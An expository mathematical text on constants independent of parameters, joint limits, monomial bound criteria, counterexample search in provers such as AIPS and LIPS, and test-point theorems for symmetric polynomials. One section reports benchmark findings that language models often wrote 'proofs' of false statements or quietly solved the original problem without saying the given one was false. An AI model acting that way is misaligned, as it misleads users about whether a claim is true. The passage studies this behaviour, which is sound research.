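Many theorems bound a quantity by a constant "independent of n", where n might be the number of variables, the number of terms in a sum or the dimension of a space. This means that one constant must work for every n. A proof that only gives a suitable constant for each n separately establishes a much weaker result, because those constants may grow without bound as n increases.

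The standard example is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Suppose a model outputs the claim that this sum is at most 10 for every n. The sum is about 2.93 at n = 10, 5.19 at n = 100, 7.49 at n = 1000 and 9.79 at n = 10,000, so the claim holds in all four tests. *A002387* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives 12,367 as the first n at which the sum exceeds 10, so the claim is false from there on. Rosetta Code's *Harmonic series* gives the sum at n = 12,367 as about 10.000043, so the claim fails by very little at first.

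Checking how the sum grows is much quicker. The term 1/k is larger than the area under the curve 1/x between k and k + 1, because the curve starts at 1/k and falls. Adding these areas shows that the sum is greater than ln(n + 1), which grows without limit, so no constant can bound the sum for every n. Comparing the numerical values with each other, instead of with 10, also suggests that the sum is unbounded. Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3, which is ln 10, and the additions show no sign of shrinking.

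Numerical testing would be infeasible if the bound were 100 instead of 10. According to OEIS's *A082912*, the sum first exceeds 100 when n is about 1.5 × 10⁴³. A computer that added a billion terms a second would need more than 10²⁶ years to reach that n.

An induction can hide a constant that grows with n. Suppose a proof assumes that the sum up to n is "at most a constant", adds 1/(n + 1), and concludes that the new sum is still at most a constant, since the added number is below 1. Each step is true for a single n. But the constant increases at each step, and after n steps the increases add up to the sum that the proof was supposed to bound. Writing the constant as C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on makes the error visible.

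A proof may also overlook how its bound depends on a function. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) records a model's mistake with bounds involving the second derivative f″ of a function f. The model assumed that f″ never changes sign, then derived an error bound by treating f″ as constant. The result seemed convincing at first, and only detailed checking revealed the mistake.

The trapezium rule estimates the area under f between 0 and 1 as (f(0) + f(1))/2. If f″ is constant, the error is exactly |f″|/12. Suppose a careless proof generalises from this case and claims that the error is at most |f″(0)|/12 whenever f″ keeps its sign. Testing the claim on f(x) = xⁿ with n ≥ 3 shows that it is false. The second derivative is never negative on the interval and is zero at x = 0, so the claimed bound is zero, but the error is 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), which is 1/4 at n = 3 and approaches 1/2 as n increases.

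Limits can also show that a statement needs a restriction on its parameters. Analysts write f ≪ g when f ≤ C·g for some constant C that doesn't depend on the variables. Khaitan and Ganesh (2025), in *O-Forge*, which describes a program for proving such estimates, discuss the following one from a question on the website MathOverflow. Let S(h, m) be the sum over d = 0, 1, 2, … of

(2d + 1) / [2h² (1 + d(d+1)/h²) (1 + d(d+1)/(h²m²))²].

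The estimate S(h, m) ≪ 1 + log(m²) is stated without a range for h or m, but it fails when either is small. The d = 0 term of the sum is 1/(2h²), and all the other terms are positive. At h = 0.01 that term alone is 5000, while the right side does not depend on h, so no constant works as h → 0. At m = 0.5 the right side is about −0.39, which cannot bound a positive sum. If h and m are both at least 1, neither problem arises and the estimate is true. A missing range is worth finding even when the author's intention is clear, because a later step may use the estimate outside that range. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* instructs its checker to count an omitted parameter range as an error where the problem requires one.

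Another test is whether a quantity moves in the right direction as a parameter changes. If increasing a parameter enlarges the set over which we take a minimum, the minimum cannot rise, so a formula for it that increases with the parameter is wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to optimisation models written by AI. Its tests change the input data and check whether the model's response is what sensitivity analysis requires. They cannot raise a false alarm, but the paper also proves limits on what they can detect.

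### Joint limits

Sending one variable to a limit while the others stay fixed can miss a failure that occurs only when several of them move together. Consider the expression

n·xⁿ(1 − x)

for x between 0 and 1, and the claim that once n is large enough, it is at most 0.1 for every x. At x = 1 it is zero. For any fixed x below 1, the factor xⁿ shrinks exponentially while n grows only linearly, so the expression tends to zero. With x = 0.9, for example, it is about 0.35 at n = 10 and 0.0003 at n = 100. The claim passes the test at every fixed x.

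Suppose a proof claims that, for any ε > 0, n(1 − x)xⁿ < ε for all 0 ≤ x < 1 once n is large enough. This is false because x can approach 1 as n increases. At x = 1 − 1/n, the factor 1 − x is 1/n, which cancels the n in front and leaves (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This tends to 1/e, about 0.368, and is already 0.366 at n = 100, where x = 0.99. The claim gets the order of the choices wrong. The threshold for n has to be chosen after x because it gets larger as x approaches 1, and no single threshold works for every x.

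Finding the worst x for each n gives such a path. Setting the derivative of nxⁿ(1 − x) to zero gives x = n/(n + 1), where the expression equals (n/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹. This value increases towards 1/e as n grows but never reaches it, so 1/e is the sharp constant for a bound that covers every n and x.

Limits of this kind also need care in probability. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) classifies errors in generated proofs and includes a category for arguments that omit a necessary case or boundary condition. Its example is a proof that takes limits at z + δ and z − δ without ensuring that the relevant distribution function is continuous there.

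When calculus is awkward, it often helps to find where two competing terms are the same size. Take this claim for x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0:

xy ≤ C(x + e^y).

One example is the false claim that xy ≤ C(x + e^y) for all positive x and y, where C is a constant. If x is fixed and y goes to infinity, the ratio of xy to x + e^y tends to 0. If y is fixed and x goes to infinity, the ratio tends to y. The ratio is therefore bounded in each limit, but the second bound depends on y. The two terms in x + e^y are equal when x = e^y. At that point the left side is y·e^y and the right side is 2C·e^y, so the claim fails when y > 2C.

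Replacing x by x log x on the right repairs the claim. Khaitan and Ganesh use the result, xy ≪ x log x + e^y, as their main example and prove it by splitting the domain at y = 2 log x. If y ≤ 2 log x, then xy ≤ 2x log x. If y > 2 log x, then x and y are both less than e^(y/2), so xy ≤ e^y. The constant C = 2 works in both parts. Meurer (2025), in *Terry Tao estimates package*, reported that Tao had posted a prototype program for estimates of this type in May 2025.

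### The power-law criterion

Several variables can go to infinity or zero together in infinitely many ways. For one large class of inequalities, it is enough to set each variable to a power of a single number N. These inequalities have the form f ≤ C·g, where the variables are positive and f and g are sums of monomials (products of powers, such as a²b) with positive coefficients.

With three variables, set a = Nᵘ, b = Nᵛ and c = Nʷ, where u, v and w are any real numbers. Every monomial then becomes a power of N, so a²b, for example, becomes N²ᵘ⁺ᵛ. Let F be the largest exponent in f and G the largest in g. Then f ≤ C·g holds for some constant C exactly when F ≤ G for every choice of u, v and w.

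One direction is the leading-term test. If F is greater than G for some choice, then f is at least a positive constant times N^F, while for N above 1, g is at most the sum of its coefficients times N^G. So f/g is at least a positive constant times N^(F−G), which goes to infinity with N, and no C works.

For the other direction, suppose F ≤ G for every choice, and take any positive a, b and c. We can write them as powers of the number e, with u = ln a, v = ln b and w = ln c, so every point of the domain is already of the required form with N = e. At that point, each monomial in f is at most e^F, and some monomial in g equals e^G. Hence

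f ≤ (sum of the coefficients of f) · e^F,

g ≥ (smallest coefficient of g) · e^G.

Since e^F ≤ e^G, the inequality f ≤ C·g holds with C equal to the sum of the coefficients of f divided by the smallest coefficient of g. This C does not depend on the point, which completes the proof. If every variable must be at least 1, the same argument works with u, v and w non-negative.

The criterion catches failures that the simpler tests miss. Consider

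a²b ≤ C(a³ + bc²).

A proof might claim that a²b ≤ C(a³ + bc²) for some constant C and all positive a, b and c. Both sides have degree 3, so the inequality passes the scaling test. It also passes when any two variables are 1 and the third goes to zero or infinity, because the ratio of a²b to a³ + bc² never exceeds 1. But the inequality fails when b and c vary together. If a = 1, b = N and c = 1/N, then a²b is N and a³ + bc² is 1 + 1/N, so no constant C works for every N. At N = 100, for example, the two values are 100 and 1.01.

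Geometry reduces the criterion to a finite check, since it is impossible to try every u, v and w. Each monomial corresponds to the point given by its exponents, so a²b becomes (2, 1, 0). Soskin and Gekhtman (2022) prove in *On bounded ratios of minors of totally positive matrices* that f/g is bounded exactly when every point of f lies in the convex hull of the points of g, the smallest convex shape containing them. For ab and a² + b², the point (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so a bound exists. In the failed example, (2, 1, 0) is not on the segment from (3, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 2). When a point lies in the hull, its position gives the weights for a proof by weighted AM-GM.

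Soskin and Gekhtman needed the criterion to determine which ratios of products of minors (determinants of square submatrices) stay bounded over matrices whose minors are all positive. A known parametrisation turns the minors into polynomials with positive coefficients, so powers of one variable are enough to detect every unbounded ratio. For four-by-four matrices, this reduced the question to 360 linear inequalities in 70 unknowns. They then found bounded ratios that disproved a conjecture about how all such ratios factorise. Bennett, Carbery and colleagues, in *Finite bounds for Hölder-Brascamp-Lieb multilinear inequalities*, give a criterion for when integral inequalities in a certain family hold with a finite constant.

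The criterion can fail when there are minus signs, because large terms can cancel. For all u and v, the largest exponent among the terms of a² + b² is the same as among those of (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b², so counting exponents suggests that a² + b² ≤ C(a − b)² for some C. At a = b = 1 this would mean 2 ≤ 0. Substituting the powers into (a − b)² and simplifying would reveal this failure, since u = v gives zero. The same check misses the failure of a² + b² ≤ C(a − 2b)². For every fixed u and v, the ratio of a² + b² to (a − 2b)² approaches 1, 2 or 1/4 as N → ∞, but at a = 2 and b = 1 the inequality would mean 5 ≤ 0.

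The criterion also doesn't determine the value of C. For ab + bc + ca ≤ C(a² + b² + c²), the proof above gives C = 3, but the sharp constant is 1. Testing a specific constant requires keeping the coefficients. *The determinant of the second additive compound of a square matrix* (2018) uses a fact that makes this possible and also allows minus signs. If a polynomial is never negative for positive inputs, then for every choice of powers, the sum of the terms that share the largest exponent is never negative either.

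The claim that 3ab ≤ a² + b² + 100 for positive a and b correctly passes the power-law criterion, because multiplying the right side by 3/2 makes it true. As written, the claim requires a² − 3ab + b² + 100 to be nonnegative. When a and b grow at the same rate, the first three terms share the largest exponent. At a = b = N they add up to −N², so the claim fails for large N. Both sides are 300 at a = b = 10, but at a = b = 11 the left side is 363 and the right side is 342.

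## Automated search for counterexamples

A person testing a proof by hand tries a few points and limits. A program can test every link at thousands of points, and move from each one towards places where the link is closer to failing. Programs that search for proofs depend on such tests, because many of the steps open to them lead to false statements, which they would waste time trying to prove.

### Testing every link

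To test a link M₁ ≥ M₂, a program negates it and looks for a point of the domain where M₁ < M₂. A problem from the 1997 Japanese olympiad shows how the search goes. For positive a, b and c, the task is to prove

(b+c−a)²/((b+c)²+a²) + (c+a−b)²/((c+a)²+b²) + (a+b−c)²/((a+b)²+c²) ≥ 3/5.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, examine two solutions from a web forum. Both use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to show that the left side is at least

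M = (a+b+c)² / (3(a²+b²+c²) + 2(ab+bc+ca)),

and then claim that M ≥ 3/5. At a = b = c = 1 the left side and M are both 3/5, so the chain passes the equality test.

Checking a claim at a list of stored points takes the least computation of any search. The list can hold the known equality cases, a few extreme points and every point that has refuted an earlier claim about the same variables. Each point needs only one evaluation, and a point that refuted one false step often refutes the next false step too.

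If no stored point works, the program minimises M₁ − M₂ numerically. It starts at a point in the domain and follows the slope downhill until the difference stops falling. Newton's method also uses the curvature to choose the length of each move. Such a search can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point, so programs start it from many places or use simulated annealing, which occasionally moves uphill. In the Japanese problem, M − 3/5 has its highest value, zero, when a = b = c. A search that starts at (1, 1, 1) stays there because the slope is zero, while one that starts anywhere else goes downhill into negative values.

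The next method to try is an exact solver based on cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which divides space into finitely many cells on each of which the polynomials keep their sign. The solver only has to check one sample point per cell, so it can find a counterexample however small the region of failure. If no sample point violates the inequality, the inequality is proved. The running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and square roots add variables because the solver has to replace √x with a new variable y and the conditions y² = x and y ≥ 0. In practice the program sets a time limit, and a timeout leaves the inequality neither proved nor disproved.

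Finally, the program confirms any violation in exact arithmetic. At a = b = 1 and c = 1/2, M is 25/43, which is less than 3/5 because 125 is less than 129, so the link is false. This point does not refute the theorem, since the left side of the original inequality is 151/221 there, or about 0.683, which is greater than 3/5.

The solvers that Li and colleagues used found this point for one of the two forum solutions. For the other, the solvers found a point with b = −1, and Li and colleagues describe that proof as correct when all the variables are positive. But both solutions use the same M, so (1, 1, 1/2) refutes both. A search that returns a point outside the intended domain is worth rerunning with the missing condition added.

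### Rounding near an equality case

Rounding matters near an equality case because the two sides agree in most of the 16 or so significant digits a computer normally keeps.

Rounding can make a true inequality seem to fail or hide a counterexample to a false one. This is easier to see on a calculator that keeps three digits. The inequality a² + b² ≥ 2ab is always true, and at a = 1.07 and b = 1.12 its two sides are exactly 2.3993 and 2.3968. The calculator rounds a² from 1.1449 to 1.14 and b² from 1.2544 to 1.25, so the left side becomes 2.39. It rounds ab from 1.1984 to 1.20, so the right side becomes 2.40 and the inequality seems to fail. The same rounded values make the reverse claim, 2ab ≥ a² + b², seem to hold, although it is false whenever a and b differ.

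With sixteen-digit arithmetic, rounding errors can still obscure the sign of the difference, but only closer to the equality case. With a = 1 + 10⁻⁹ and b = 1 − 10⁻⁹, the true difference between the two sides is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but the numbers near 2 that the computer can store are at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. Numerical minimisation leads into this region because the smallest possible difference in a true inequality with an equality case is zero. A successful search therefore ends where the computed sign doesn't show whether the inequality holds.

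Constraints also cause false alarms, because most numerical methods satisfy them only approximately. For example, if a + b + c = 3, then ab + bc + ca ≤ 3. At a = b = c = 1.000001, exact arithmetic confirms that ab + bc + ca exceeds 3 (it is about 3.000006), but the point is not a counterexample because a + b + c = 3.000003. An exact check therefore has to test the hypotheses as well as the inequality.

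Minimisation usually helps with a false inequality because it moves from a slight violation to a larger one. Take the earlier false claim that a⁴ + b⁴ − 2 ≥ 3.2(a − b)² when a + b = 2. At (1.1, 0.9), the left side falls short by 0.0078. Minimising the left side minus the right leads to about (1.447, 0.553), where the shortfall is 0.08. The nearby point (7/5, 3/5) satisfies the constraint exactly, and there the left side is exactly 1.9712 and the right side is exactly 2.048.

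Expressions containing roots or exponentials cannot always be evaluated as exact fractions. Interval arithmetic instead stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. If the upper bound for M₁ is below the lower bound for M₂, the link is certainly false. If the two intervals overlap, the program can repeat the calculation with more digits. At an equality case the intervals overlap however many digits are used, so a program that repeats the calculation until they separate will never stop.

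### Discarding steps that lose equality

AIPS, a 2024 program by Wei and colleagues, applies the rule for chains and discards any derived inequality in which equality no longer holds at the expected point, usually a = b = c. It does not need to search for counterexamples.

One of the expressions it starts from is

√(a²+2bc) + √(b²+2ca) + √(c²+2ab).

Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a function's values with its value at the average, implies that this expression is at most √3(a + b + c). Both sides equal 3√3, about 5.196, at (1, 1, 1), so this bound passes the check. The weaker bound 2(a + b + c) is also true, but it equals 6 at that point, so it fails the check. Discarding it is correct if equality holds in the final inequality at (1, 1, 1).

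AIPS first used the check to make its own training data, generating 191,643 inequalities from thousands of random cyclic expressions in eight hours on 32 processors. Wei and colleagues used these to train a neural network that ranks unfinished proofs by how hard they look. In a 2024 comparison, AIPS with this ranking proved 10 of 20 olympiad problems within 90 minutes each. The same algebra engine proved four with a plain breadth-first search, which shows how much the order of the search mattered. GPT-4 proved none and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved one.

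The check takes almost no computation, but it requires a known equality case and cannot reject a false inequality for which equality still holds in that case.

### Discarding steps that have a counterexample

Li and colleagues avoided both limitations in LIPS, a program that combines the language model GPT-4o with algebra software and writes its proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. Some steps rewrite the goal in an equivalent form, and GPT-4o proposes most of these. Other steps apply a known inequality, such as AM-GM. These steps are valid, but they may replace the goal with a stronger one that is false. LIPS lists every way to apply the inequalities in its library to the goal, then searches for a counterexample to each resulting goal.

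The search tries stored counterexamples first, then four CAD-based solvers, then a numerical minimiser if the solvers fail. It has a five-second time limit. A short limit makes sense because, in separate tests, the solvers either settled a problem in under five minutes or gained nothing from more time.

The main example in the paper concerns positive a, b and c with a² + b² + c² = 1. The goal is

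1/(a²+2) + 1/(b²+2) + 1/(c²+2) ≤ 1/(6ab+c²) + 1/(6bc+a²) + 1/(6ca+b²).

At a = b = c = 1/√3, each denominator is 7/3 and both sides are 9/7. LIPS finds 162 ways to apply the two-variable AM-GM inequality, u² + v² ≥ 2uv, to part of this goal, but only six of them produce a new goal that is true.

One of the rejected steps sets u = a and v = √2, which gives a² + 2 ≥ 2√2·a. Replacing the three denominators on the left in this way changes the goal to

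1/(2√2·a) + 1/(2√2·b) + 1/(2√2·c) ≤ 1/(6ab+c²) + 1/(6bc+a²) + 1/(6ca+b²).

At a = b = c = 1/√3 the right side is still 9/7, about 1.29, but the left side has risen to about 1.84. Interval arithmetic needs very few digits to confirm that the left side is larger. Since 1/√3 is below 0.578 and √2 is below 1.415, the left side is greater than 3/(2 × 1.415 × 0.578), which is more than 1.83. The step fails because AM-GM is an equality here only when a = √2, and the constraint keeps a below 1. Any other step that is strict at a = b = c = 1/√3 also fails there, so storing this point saves the solvers a lot of computation.

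The six survivors set u and v to two different variables. For example, 6ab ≤ 3a² + 3b², which is an equality when a = b. This replaces the denominator 6ab + c² with 3a² + 3b² + c², and the constraint turns that into 3 − 2c². After the matching replacements, writing x for a², y for b² and z for c² gives the goal

1/(x+2) + 1/(y+2) + 1/(z+2) ≤ 1/(3−2x) + 1/(3−2y) + 1/(3−2z), with x + y + z = 1.

LIPS finishes with the tangent at the equality case, x = 1/3. For x between 0 and 1,

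1/(3−2x) − 1/(x+2) ≥ (9/49)(3x − 1).

Adding the same bounds for y and z makes the right side (9/49)(3 − 3), which is zero, and the proof is complete.

The same example also contains a false goal that keeps its equality case. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the three fractions on the right shows that they add up to at least 9/7, which leaves

1/(a²+2) + 1/(b²+2) + 1/(c²+2) ≤ 9/7.

Both sides are 9/7 at a = b = c, so the equality check would accept this goal. But when a² = 0.8 and b² = c² = 0.1, the left side is about 1.310, which is more than 9/7 (about 1.286). The claim fails everywhere except at the equality case. Li and colleagues still print it among three goals that they give GPT-4o to rank, so their filter apparently did not remove it.

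### What the LIPS results measure

Li and colleagues compared the two filters on the 20 olympiad problems from the AIPS tests. Their counterexample search pruned a larger share of the candidate steps on 13 problems, and the average improvement over all 20 was 7.92%. The comparison doesn't show how many false goals remain, or how many more problems a prover can solve as a result.

The result for the other seven problems is a little surprising. A goal that has lost the equality case is false at that point, so a complete search for counterexamples would catch everything the equality check catches. If the equality check pruned more on some of these problems, either the solvers missed a counterexample or AIPS's additional rules about the form of a goal removed the extra goals. The two filters are easy to combine by making any known equality case the first stored point.

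LIPS proved 76.3% of 161 competition-style inequalities within 90 minutes each. The CAD-based solvers alone settled 59.0%, and the commercial algebra system Mathematica settled 57.1%, but neither produced a proof that a person could read. Ranking the goals was again important, since replacing the language model's ranking with a random choice reduced the success rate on a set of 41 problems from 95.1% to 41.2%. LIPS used GPT-4o for these results, and the general-purpose models of 2026 can solve many olympiad problems without such a framework.

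### Whether language models look for counterexamples

If a user asks a model to prove a false inequality, a counterexample would be a more useful answer. In the BrokenMath tests described earlier, even the best of the ten models often gave a "proof" instead, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so for 70.2% of the false statements.

Some of the false statements have very small counterexamples. One, altered from a problem in the 2025 USA olympiad, concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. It assumes that, for some positive integer k below n, whenever a real polynomial a_k xᵏ + … + a₁x + a₀ divides P, at least one of the coefficients a₀, …, a_k is zero. The altered problem is to prove that all roots of P are real. The polynomial x² + 1 is a counterexample with n = 2 and k = 1. No real linear polynomial divides it, so any divisor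 a₁x + a₀ must have a₁ = 0, but both roots of x² + 1 are nonreal.

Petrov and colleagues also told the models to check whether a problem was correct before solving it. This lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement across the models came from answers that solved the original problem without telling the user that the statement was false, which a mathematician would probably want to know. Presenting the false theorem as the model's own work raised the rate of false proofs by up to 15.6 points, which is a bad sign for systems that propose their own lemmas. Choosing among several answers helped only modestly, because models acting as judges often chose a false proof over a correct refutation.

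These models date from 2025. In the later test, GPT-5.5 usually avoided claiming to have proved the altered research statements, but a model can decline to prove a statement without finding a counterexample.

Computer programs provide a more direct test of that skill. The claim that a program is correct covers every valid input, just as an inequality covers every point of its domain, and one valid input on which the program fails refutes it. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 incorrect programs from programming contests and asked models to write code that would produce a failing input. They favoured programs that had passed many of the contest's tests and removed those that random inputs broke within a minute.

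The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples to 8.9% of the programs, or 9.3% when it could also see a correct solution. Its contest rating suggested that it could solve about 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. Sinha and colleagues found that the models rarely searched for a counterexample by running many inputs, as people often do. Telling the models to search did not raise o3-mini's overall rate, but o3-mini then found counterexamples to a further 6% of the programs that its other attempts had missed. These models are out of date, and the selection made the test deliberately hard. Still, the benefit of running a search also applies to inequalities, where evaluating a point is usually much easier than judging a program's output.

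Training can improve a model's ability to find counterexamples. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make practice problems by deleting a hypothesis from a proved theorem. For example, x² ≥ x holds for every x ≥ 1, but without that condition it is false, and x = 1/2 is a counterexample. Any counterexample must violate the deleted hypothesis, or the original theorem would be false. The training therefore rewards the model for proving that its candidate violates the hypothesis, even if it cannot complete the rest of the proof.

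The method produced about 575,000 candidate problems. Not all of them have a counterexample, because a theorem may not need every hypothesis that its proof uses. An 8-billion-parameter model proposed counterexamples, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote proofs in Lean that they worked. On 1,058 problems based on textbook counterexamples, the pair solved 222 at the first attempt, while the best existing model in the comparison solved 127. With nine attempts, the totals were 302 and 224. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, drawn from steps that a proof-writing system had proposed, the pair refuted 213 at the first attempt and the next-best models refuted 144.

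The success rate on the textbook problems was modest, at about a fifth, although some of the problems contain translation errors and may have no solution. The researchers blame part of the shortfall on the models' size, since the smaller one sometimes ignored the suggested counterexample and the larger one got simple calculations wrong. However, a tester can tolerate many wrong suggestions, because substituting a proposed point into an inequality quickly shows whether the point violates it.

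### False subgoals in proofs about entropy

A prover for entropy inequalities has the same difficulty with false goals as LIPS. The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty of a random variable X, and H(X, Y) measures the uncertainty of X and Y together. In *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to prove that a combination of entropies is never negative. At each step, the model proposes a term known to be non-negative, and the program subtracts it from the expression. The proof is complete when the expression is zero. A badly chosen term can leave an expression that is sometimes negative, and no later step can then complete the proof on that branch.

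For problems with up to nine variables, the program looks for such branches by linear programming, which optimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. With ten or more variables, the calculation becomes too large, so the program skips it. Turning the filter on or off had little effect on accuracy. Ranking again mattered much more, as choosing branches at random reduced the number of proofs from 25 out of 30 to 7.

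The finished system proved 51 of 60 inequalities with ten to fifteen variables (85%), while GPT-5.5 proved one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved none. The comparison favours the small model, which trained on problems from the same generator as the test and had a search program to check its steps. The general-purpose models answered through their websites with no worked examples. The result is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.5 would notice a false subgoal.

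For larger problems, Wong and colleagues suggest making some variables constant or equal to each other. A true inequality holds in every such special case, so a failure refutes the original. For example, the false claim that H(X, Y) ≥ H(X) + H(Y) holds when Y is constant, because both sides equal H(X). It fails when Y equals X and X is a fair coin toss, because the left side is one bit and the right side is two.

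Some false inequalities pass every check of this type. Let I(X; Y) be the number of bits of information that X gives about Y, and let I(X; Y | Z) be the number it gives to someone who already knows Z. The inequality I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Y | Z) holds whenever any of the three variables is constant or any two are equal, but it fails when X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and Z records whether they match. The left side is then zero because X alone gives no information about Y, and the right side is one bit because someone who knows Z can work out Y from X.

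## What finitely many test cases can and cannot prove

Passing a test is normally weak evidence for an inequality. But for some classes of inequality, a theorem guarantees that if the inequality holds at certain points, it holds everywhere, so a few evaluations are a complete proof.

### Three points that settle a symmetric cubic

Let f(a, b, c) be a symmetric homogeneous polynomial of degree 3. It is non-negative for all non-negative a, b and c exactly when f(1, 1, 1), f(1, 1, 0) and f(1, 0, 0) are all non-negative.

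Schur's inequality is a standard example. For non-negative a, b and c, it states that

a(a−b)(a−c) + b(b−c)(b−a) + c(c−a)(c−b) ≥ 0.

The left side is 0 at (1, 1, 1), 0 at (1, 1, 0) and 1 at (1, 0, 0), so the inequality is true.

Three points are enough because a symmetric homogeneous cubic in three variables has only three free coefficients. One multiplies a³ + b³ + c³, one multiplies the sum of the six terms like a²b, and one multiplies abc. The three values therefore determine the whole polynomial. Write U for the left side of Schur's inequality and V for

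½(a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b) − 3abc.

Each of U, V and abc is 1 at one of the three points and 0 at the other two, so

f = f(1, 0, 0)·U + f(1, 1, 0)·V + f(1, 1, 1)·abc.

V is never negative by AM-GM on its six terms, and U is never negative by Schur's inequality. If the three values are non-negative, so is f.

This argument uses Schur's inequality, so using it to prove Schur's inequality would be circular. *Collision Positivity for Three-Variable Symmetric Monomial Inequalities* (Sun, 2026) recalls a short direct proof. By symmetry we can assume a ≥ b ≥ c. The first two terms add up to (a − b)[a(a − c) − b(b − c)], which is non-negative because a ≥ b and a − c ≥ b − c. The third term is c times a product of two numbers that are both zero or negative, so it is non-negative too.

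The test also finds sharp constants. Suppose we want the smallest k for which all non-negative a, b and c satisfy

a³ + b³ + c³ + k·abc ≥ (a + b + c)³/4.

At (1, 1, 1) the inequality becomes 3 + k ≥ 27/4, at (1, 1, 0) it becomes 2 ≥ 2, and at (1, 0, 0) it becomes 1 ≥ 1/4. The answer is k = 15/4, and no further proof is necessary.

A false claim can hold at all three points if it doesn't meet the theorem's hypotheses. For example, a²b + b²c + c²a ≤ (a + b + c)³/8 holds at all three, but at (2, 1, 0) the left side is 4 and the right side is 3.375. The theorem doesn't apply because the left side is cyclic but not symmetric. It also doesn't apply to (a + b + c − 1.5)² ≥ 0.1, which is symmetric but not homogeneous. This claim holds at the three points, where the sum is 3, 2 and 1, but fails at (½, ½, ½).

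Timofte (2004), in *Differential Estimate for n-ary Forms on Closed Orthants*, states the test for n variables and credits it to a 1987 paper by Choi, Lam and Reznick. The n test points are (1, 0, …, 0), (1, 1, 0, …, 0), and so on up to (1, 1, …, 1). Timofte also extends the test to non-homogeneous symmetric polynomials of degree at most 3, provided the sum of the variables is constant. The smallest value then occurs at a point whose non-zero coordinates are all equal.

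The theorem gives bounds for an example from the section on equality cases, the expression ab + bc + ca − abc with a + b + c = 3, which has neither its maximum nor its minimum at the symmetric point. The points to test are (1, 1, 1), (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (3, 0, 0), where the expression equals 2, 2.25 and 0. Applying the theorem to the expression and to its negative shows that the expression always lies between 0 and 2.25.

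### The half-degree principle

The cubic test is a special case of a theorem that Timofte published in 2003, the half-degree principle. It concerns a symmetric polynomial f of degree d ≥ 2 in n real variables, which need not be homogeneous. Write ⌊d/2⌋ for half the degree, rounded down. Riener (2014), in *Symmetric semi-algebraic sets and non-negativity of symmetric polynomials*, gives an elementary proof of both parts:

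- f is non-negative for all real inputs if and only if it is non-negative at every point with at most k distinct coordinates, where k is the larger of 2 and ⌊d/2⌋.
- f is non-negative for all non-negative inputs if and only if it is non-negative at every such point with at most ⌊d/2⌋ distinct non-zero coordinates.

For a cubic, ⌊d/2⌋ is 1, so with non-negative inputs the only points to test are (t, t, t), (t, t, 0) and (t, 0, 0). If the cubic is homogeneous, it is enough to test t = 1, which gives the three points above.

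With three variables and degree 4 or 5, the reason for the principle is fairly simple. Any symmetric polynomial in a, b and c is a polynomial in a + b + c, ab + bc + ca and abc. The square of abc has degree 6, so it cannot appear. If we keep a + b + c and ab + bc + ca constant, f is therefore linear in abc, and its minimum occurs where abc is as large or as small as possible. Now a, b and c are the three roots of

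x³ − (a + b + c)x² + (ab + bc + ca)x − abc.

Changing abc slides the graph of this cubic up or down. The three roots stay real until two of them merge. If the roots must also be non-negative, the slide may have to stop earlier, when one reaches zero. So the minimum is at a point where two variables are equal or one is zero. *On the degree and half degree principle for symmetric polynomials* (Riener, 2010) uses the same picture of moving roots for n variables.

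### Why the three points fail for quartics

One degree higher, the three-point test no longer works. Write s for a² + b² + c² and q for ab + bc + ca, and consider the claim that

(s − 1.5q)² − 0.01q² ≥ 0

for all non-negative a, b and c. The left side is 2.16 at (1, 1, 1), 0.24 at (1, 1, 0) and 1 at (1, 0, 0). But near (1, 1, 0.177), s is almost exactly 1.5q, so the square nearly vanishes and the left side is about −0.018. In whole numbers, (6, 6, 1) gives s = 73 and q = 48, and the left side is 1 − 23.04 = −22.04.

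Adding more points would not help, because no fixed finite list can settle all symmetric quartics. Given any finite list of non-negative points other than the origin, choose a number m above 1 that differs from s/q at every point on the list. Then (s − mq)² is positive at all of them, and it stays positive if we subtract a small enough positive multiple of q². The result is negative wherever s = mq, and such points exist because s/q takes every value from 1 upwards. Timofte notes that finite test sets do exist for symmetric quartics, and for quintics with non-negative variables, but they depend on the polynomial.

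The half-degree principle still reduces a homogeneous quartic in three variables to polynomials in one variable. For real inputs, it is enough to test (t, 1, 1) for every t, together with (1, 0, 0). This gives a quick derivation of a result in Cirtoaje (2009), in *Cyclic Homogeneous Polynomial Inequalities*, about the family

a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ + r(a²b² + b²c² + c²a²) + (2p − r − 1)abc(a + b + c) ≥ p[ab(a² + b²) + bc(b² + c²) + ca(c² + a²)].

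At (1, 0, 0) this reads 1 ≥ 0. At (t, 1, 1), the left side minus the right side factors as

(t − 1)²[(t − p + 1)² + r + 1 − p²].

The square bracket is non-negative for every real t exactly when r ≥ p² − 1. That is Cirtoaje's condition for the inequality to hold for all real a, b and c.

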